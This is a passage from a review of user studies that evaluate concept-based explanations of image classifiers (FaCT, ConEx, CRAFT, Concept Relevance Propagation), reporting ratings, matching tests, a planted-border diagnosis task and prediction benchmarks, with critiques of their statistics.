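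Only prediction and diagnosis require an explanation to be right about the classifier. If someone replaced the three contributions with random numbers, the explanation would look just as clear and the beaks would be just as easy to recognise. Some researchers run no user study. Herdt and Otero Baguer, for example, tested only whether their crops led the network to the right class.

### Ratings

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts from a DenseNet-121 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they seemed. Of these concepts, 200 came from FaCT's dictionaries, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and the other 60 were single neurons of the B-cos network. Each question showed the ten images that activated a concept most, with a presence map below each image. For both layers, the volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the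 single neurons.

The researchers also made a version of each FaCT question without the maps, to test whether showing a concept's location makes it easier to understand. No volunteer saw both versions for the same concept. On average the maps raised the ratings, by about half a point for early-layer concepts, which are often simple patterns that are hard to pick out from ten whole photographs. Ratings rose by 2.5 points for a concept representing upward-facing curves and by 3 points for one representing backgrounds.

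The half-point gain is probably an overestimate. The published comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less when rated without maps. With 38 volunteers in ten groups, only about four people rated each version, so some of those concepts must have scored low by chance. A second group of raters would probably have given them higher scores even without maps.

The volunteers never had to say what a concept was. This was reasonable because, as noted in the instructions, a pattern can be easy to see but hard to put into words. But without descriptions, the results can't show which volunteers understood a concept and which only thought they did.

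Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to rate ConEx's lists of concepts for ten ImageNet classes. The average scores out of 10 were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts fitted the class. The participants did not rate another method's lists for comparison. The high scores are also unsurprising, because GPT-4o had written the concepts as typical attributes of each class. People would probably agree that "floppy ears" fits golden retrievers even if the classifier ignored ears.

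### Recognising a concept

The same 58 people also took a test with right and wrong answers. They saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated with example images. They had to choose the candidate that matched the highlighted concept. They also said which candidates they recognised and described those in one or two words. The researchers converted the descriptions to word vectors to measure how similar the descriptions were.

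The test compared ConEx with two methods that find concepts without starting from words. ACE (2019) cuts pictures into segments and clusters the segments' activations, and MCD (2023) is a decomposition method.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people recognised | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | Similarity of descriptions of different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
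| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure, including the last, where lower is better. Its concepts are therefore easier to recognise and to tell apart than those of the other two methods. The results for ACE and MCD suggest that people can feel they recognise a concept without being able to match it correctly. People said they recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.35), but they matched far fewer of MCD's correctly.

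The matching scores are also hard to compare with guessing. One random pick out of five would be right 20 per cent of the time, but participants could pick up to three candidates. If an answer counted as correct whenever the right candidate was among the picks, someone who always picked three at random would score 60 per cent, slightly above the score for ACE.

A more basic limit is that participants can match pictures by appearance without thinking about the classifier. If the highlighted region is a beak and one candidate shows beaks, the answer is obvious even if the beak had no effect on the class score. In Zhang and colleagues' similar test of ICE, PCA had the lowest matching score but reproduced the network's predictions best. Concepts that are easy to recognise therefore don't necessarily give the most accurate description of the network.

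Fel and colleagues tested recognition with an odd-one-out task. They showed 73 volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning, sets of five image crops, four from one of CRAFT's concepts and the fifth from another concept in the same class. The machine-learning specialists found the odd one out 70 per cent of the time and the others 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

When the crops came from the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, but only the non-specialists' improvement was statistically significant. In a second task, both groups saw a crop that belonged to a concept and to one of its sub-concepts, and they chose the sub-concept as the better fit about three times out of four. This supports CRAFT's claim that splitting a concept makes it more coherent, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the sub-concepts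 separately.

### Finding a planted flaw

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could diagnose a classifier. They trained two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet pictures, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They explained both networks' decisions on pictures with the border and asked people whether the border had influenced each prediction.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and may have known nothing about AI. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five explanation methods: Concept Relevance Propagation, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and ordinary relevance propagation. The table shows the results for three of these methods.

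| Explanation | Correct when the network used the border | Correct when it did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in every column, so Integrated Gradients was almost no help. People were significantly more accurate with Concept Relevance Propagation than with any of the four heatmap methods. With Grad-CAM, people said the network had used the border in 47 per cent of the cases where it had ignored it.

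The participants' opinions did not match how useful each method was. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident in their answers, at about 77 per cent, although they were barely better than chance. Those who saw Concept Relevance Propagation were almost as confident, at about 76 per cent, and much more accurate. Concept Relevance Propagation was the most useful method but received the lowest ratings for clarity, while Integrated Gradients and ordinary relevance propagation received the highest.

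Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the extra information in their explanations may have overwhelmed some participants. Participants saw both a separate map for each concept and example images, so it is unclear which of these helped. Leaving out one at a time would have shown how much each contributed.

The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that participants knew about the border in advance, so they had to confirm or reject one suspicion rather than come up with it. Knowing about the border may also have made them more likely to blame it, which would explain why every method did better when the network used the border than when it didn't.

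The groups were also small, with 25 people each. The published margins of error, between 2 and 4 percentage points, are consistent with about 175 independent answers per group, or seven per person. But someone who misreads one explanation will probably misread the next, so answers from the same person aren't independent and the true margins are wider. The researchers say they chose this group size so that the differences in accuracy would be significant. If they chose it after seeing some results, the p-values are too low. Even so, a lead of 17 points over Grad-CAM is unlikely to be due to chance.

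### Predicting the classifier's next answer

Fel and colleagues' test of CRAFT follows a 2021 benchmark in which participants are given no suspicion to check and must work out for themselves how a classifier decides. In each of three sessions, they study five photographs, each with the classifier's answer and an explanation. They then predict the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without explanations. To do well, they have to learn something from the explanations that also applies to other pictures.

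The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves and has a bias that participants could discover. In the second, it classifies leaves using features that are hard for non-experts to see. The third uses kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet and focuses on complicated failures. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions.

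| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
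| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and Occlusion covers one patch at a time. In the "concepts only" version of CRAFT, participants saw the concepts for the class but no maps of where they appeared in each photograph. Comparing this version with the one that includes maps shows whether location adds anything once people know the concepts.

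For huskies and wolves, it added almost ten percentage points. Grad-CAM, which gives locations without concepts, was about as useful as CRAFT's concepts without locations, and the full version of CRAFT, which shows both, was clearly better than either. This is some of the best evidence that people benefit from seeing concepts and their locations together. Only 32 people used the full version and 22 used concepts only, but the difference appeared in all three sessions.

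The results for leaves give much weaker support. Every explanation helped, but the full version of CRAFT beat SmoothGrad by only 1.1 points and its own concepts-only version by 1.5. With 32 people answering 21 questions each, differences this small could easily be due to chance. In the last session, people who saw only the concepts scored 89.4 per cent, while those who also saw the maps scored 85.5 per cent.

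None of the explanations really helped with the foxes. People who saw plain gradients did as well as those who saw no explanation, and every other group did worse. Accuracy was almost eight points lower with CRAFT than with no explanation, and 13 points lower with ACE. People may have learned rules from the explanations that did not carry over to new pictures. Fel and colleagues say only that this task needs more work.

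The comparison with heatmaps is less reliable than the comparison between the two versions of CRAFT. The paper lists participants only for CRAFT and ACE, so the heatmap results probably come from the original benchmark, which tested different people at a different time. The test also doesn't check the size of each concept's contribution. Someone who learns from the example crops that a classifier relies on a certain background can predict its answers without knowing whether the background contributed 20 or 60 per cent.

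*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes CRAFT, describes a similar pattern for heatmaps, which were enough to reveal biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Fel considers two possible reasons: heatmaps may reveal too little, or the networks themselves may need to reason more like people. CRAFT was a response to the first. Its results suggest that missing information was only part of the problem, because also learning the concepts helped people in the case of huskies and wolves but not in the case of foxes.

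### Too much to take in

A joint explanation contains more information than a heatmap, and Achtibat and colleagues' low clarity ratings suggest that this makes it harder to understand. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied how people cope with this difficulty. They recruited 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, all with an academic or research affiliation. In sessions of about 90 minutes, each participant used 12 explanations of a bird classifier and identified the most and least important parts of each bird. The explanations were heatmaps, lists of concepts or prototypes like ProtoPNet's.

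The concept lists were bar charts of scores, with a line through the name of any concept that was absent from the photograph. The basic version showed no locations, and 16 of the 24 participants found it confusing. In another version, pointing at a concept's bar put a dot on the matching part of the bird. On the heatmaps and prototypes, pointing at a region showed the name of the nearest part. Participants preferred these versions to the basic ones and said they made it easier to connect names with pixels.

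This supports joining concepts to locations and suggests that the order of presentation matters. The extra information appeared only when someone asked for it, and one participant said it didn't feel like more. A slider that hid less important items also helped, and 12 people said it made the explanations less overwhelming. However, ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between versions, so a preference for one display was again not evidence that people understood the model better.

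The explanations were mock-ups, which let the researchers control exactly what people saw. The study can therefore show which displays people find easy to read, but not whether the participants would have correctly predicted a real classifier's behaviour.

Another version let participants change six parts of the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, and watch the classifier's answer and the explanation change. Half of the participants found this overwhelming, and one said it was "hard to reason about the combination of influences". But six people who had been confused by the basic concept lists used the edits to correct their reading of them, because seeing the effect of a change helped them understand what the scores meant.

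The six parts gave 64 possible birds, too many to try in a few minutes. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part, restored it and then changed the next. This is the same procedure as single ablation, so it can also miss parts that are each sufficient on their own.
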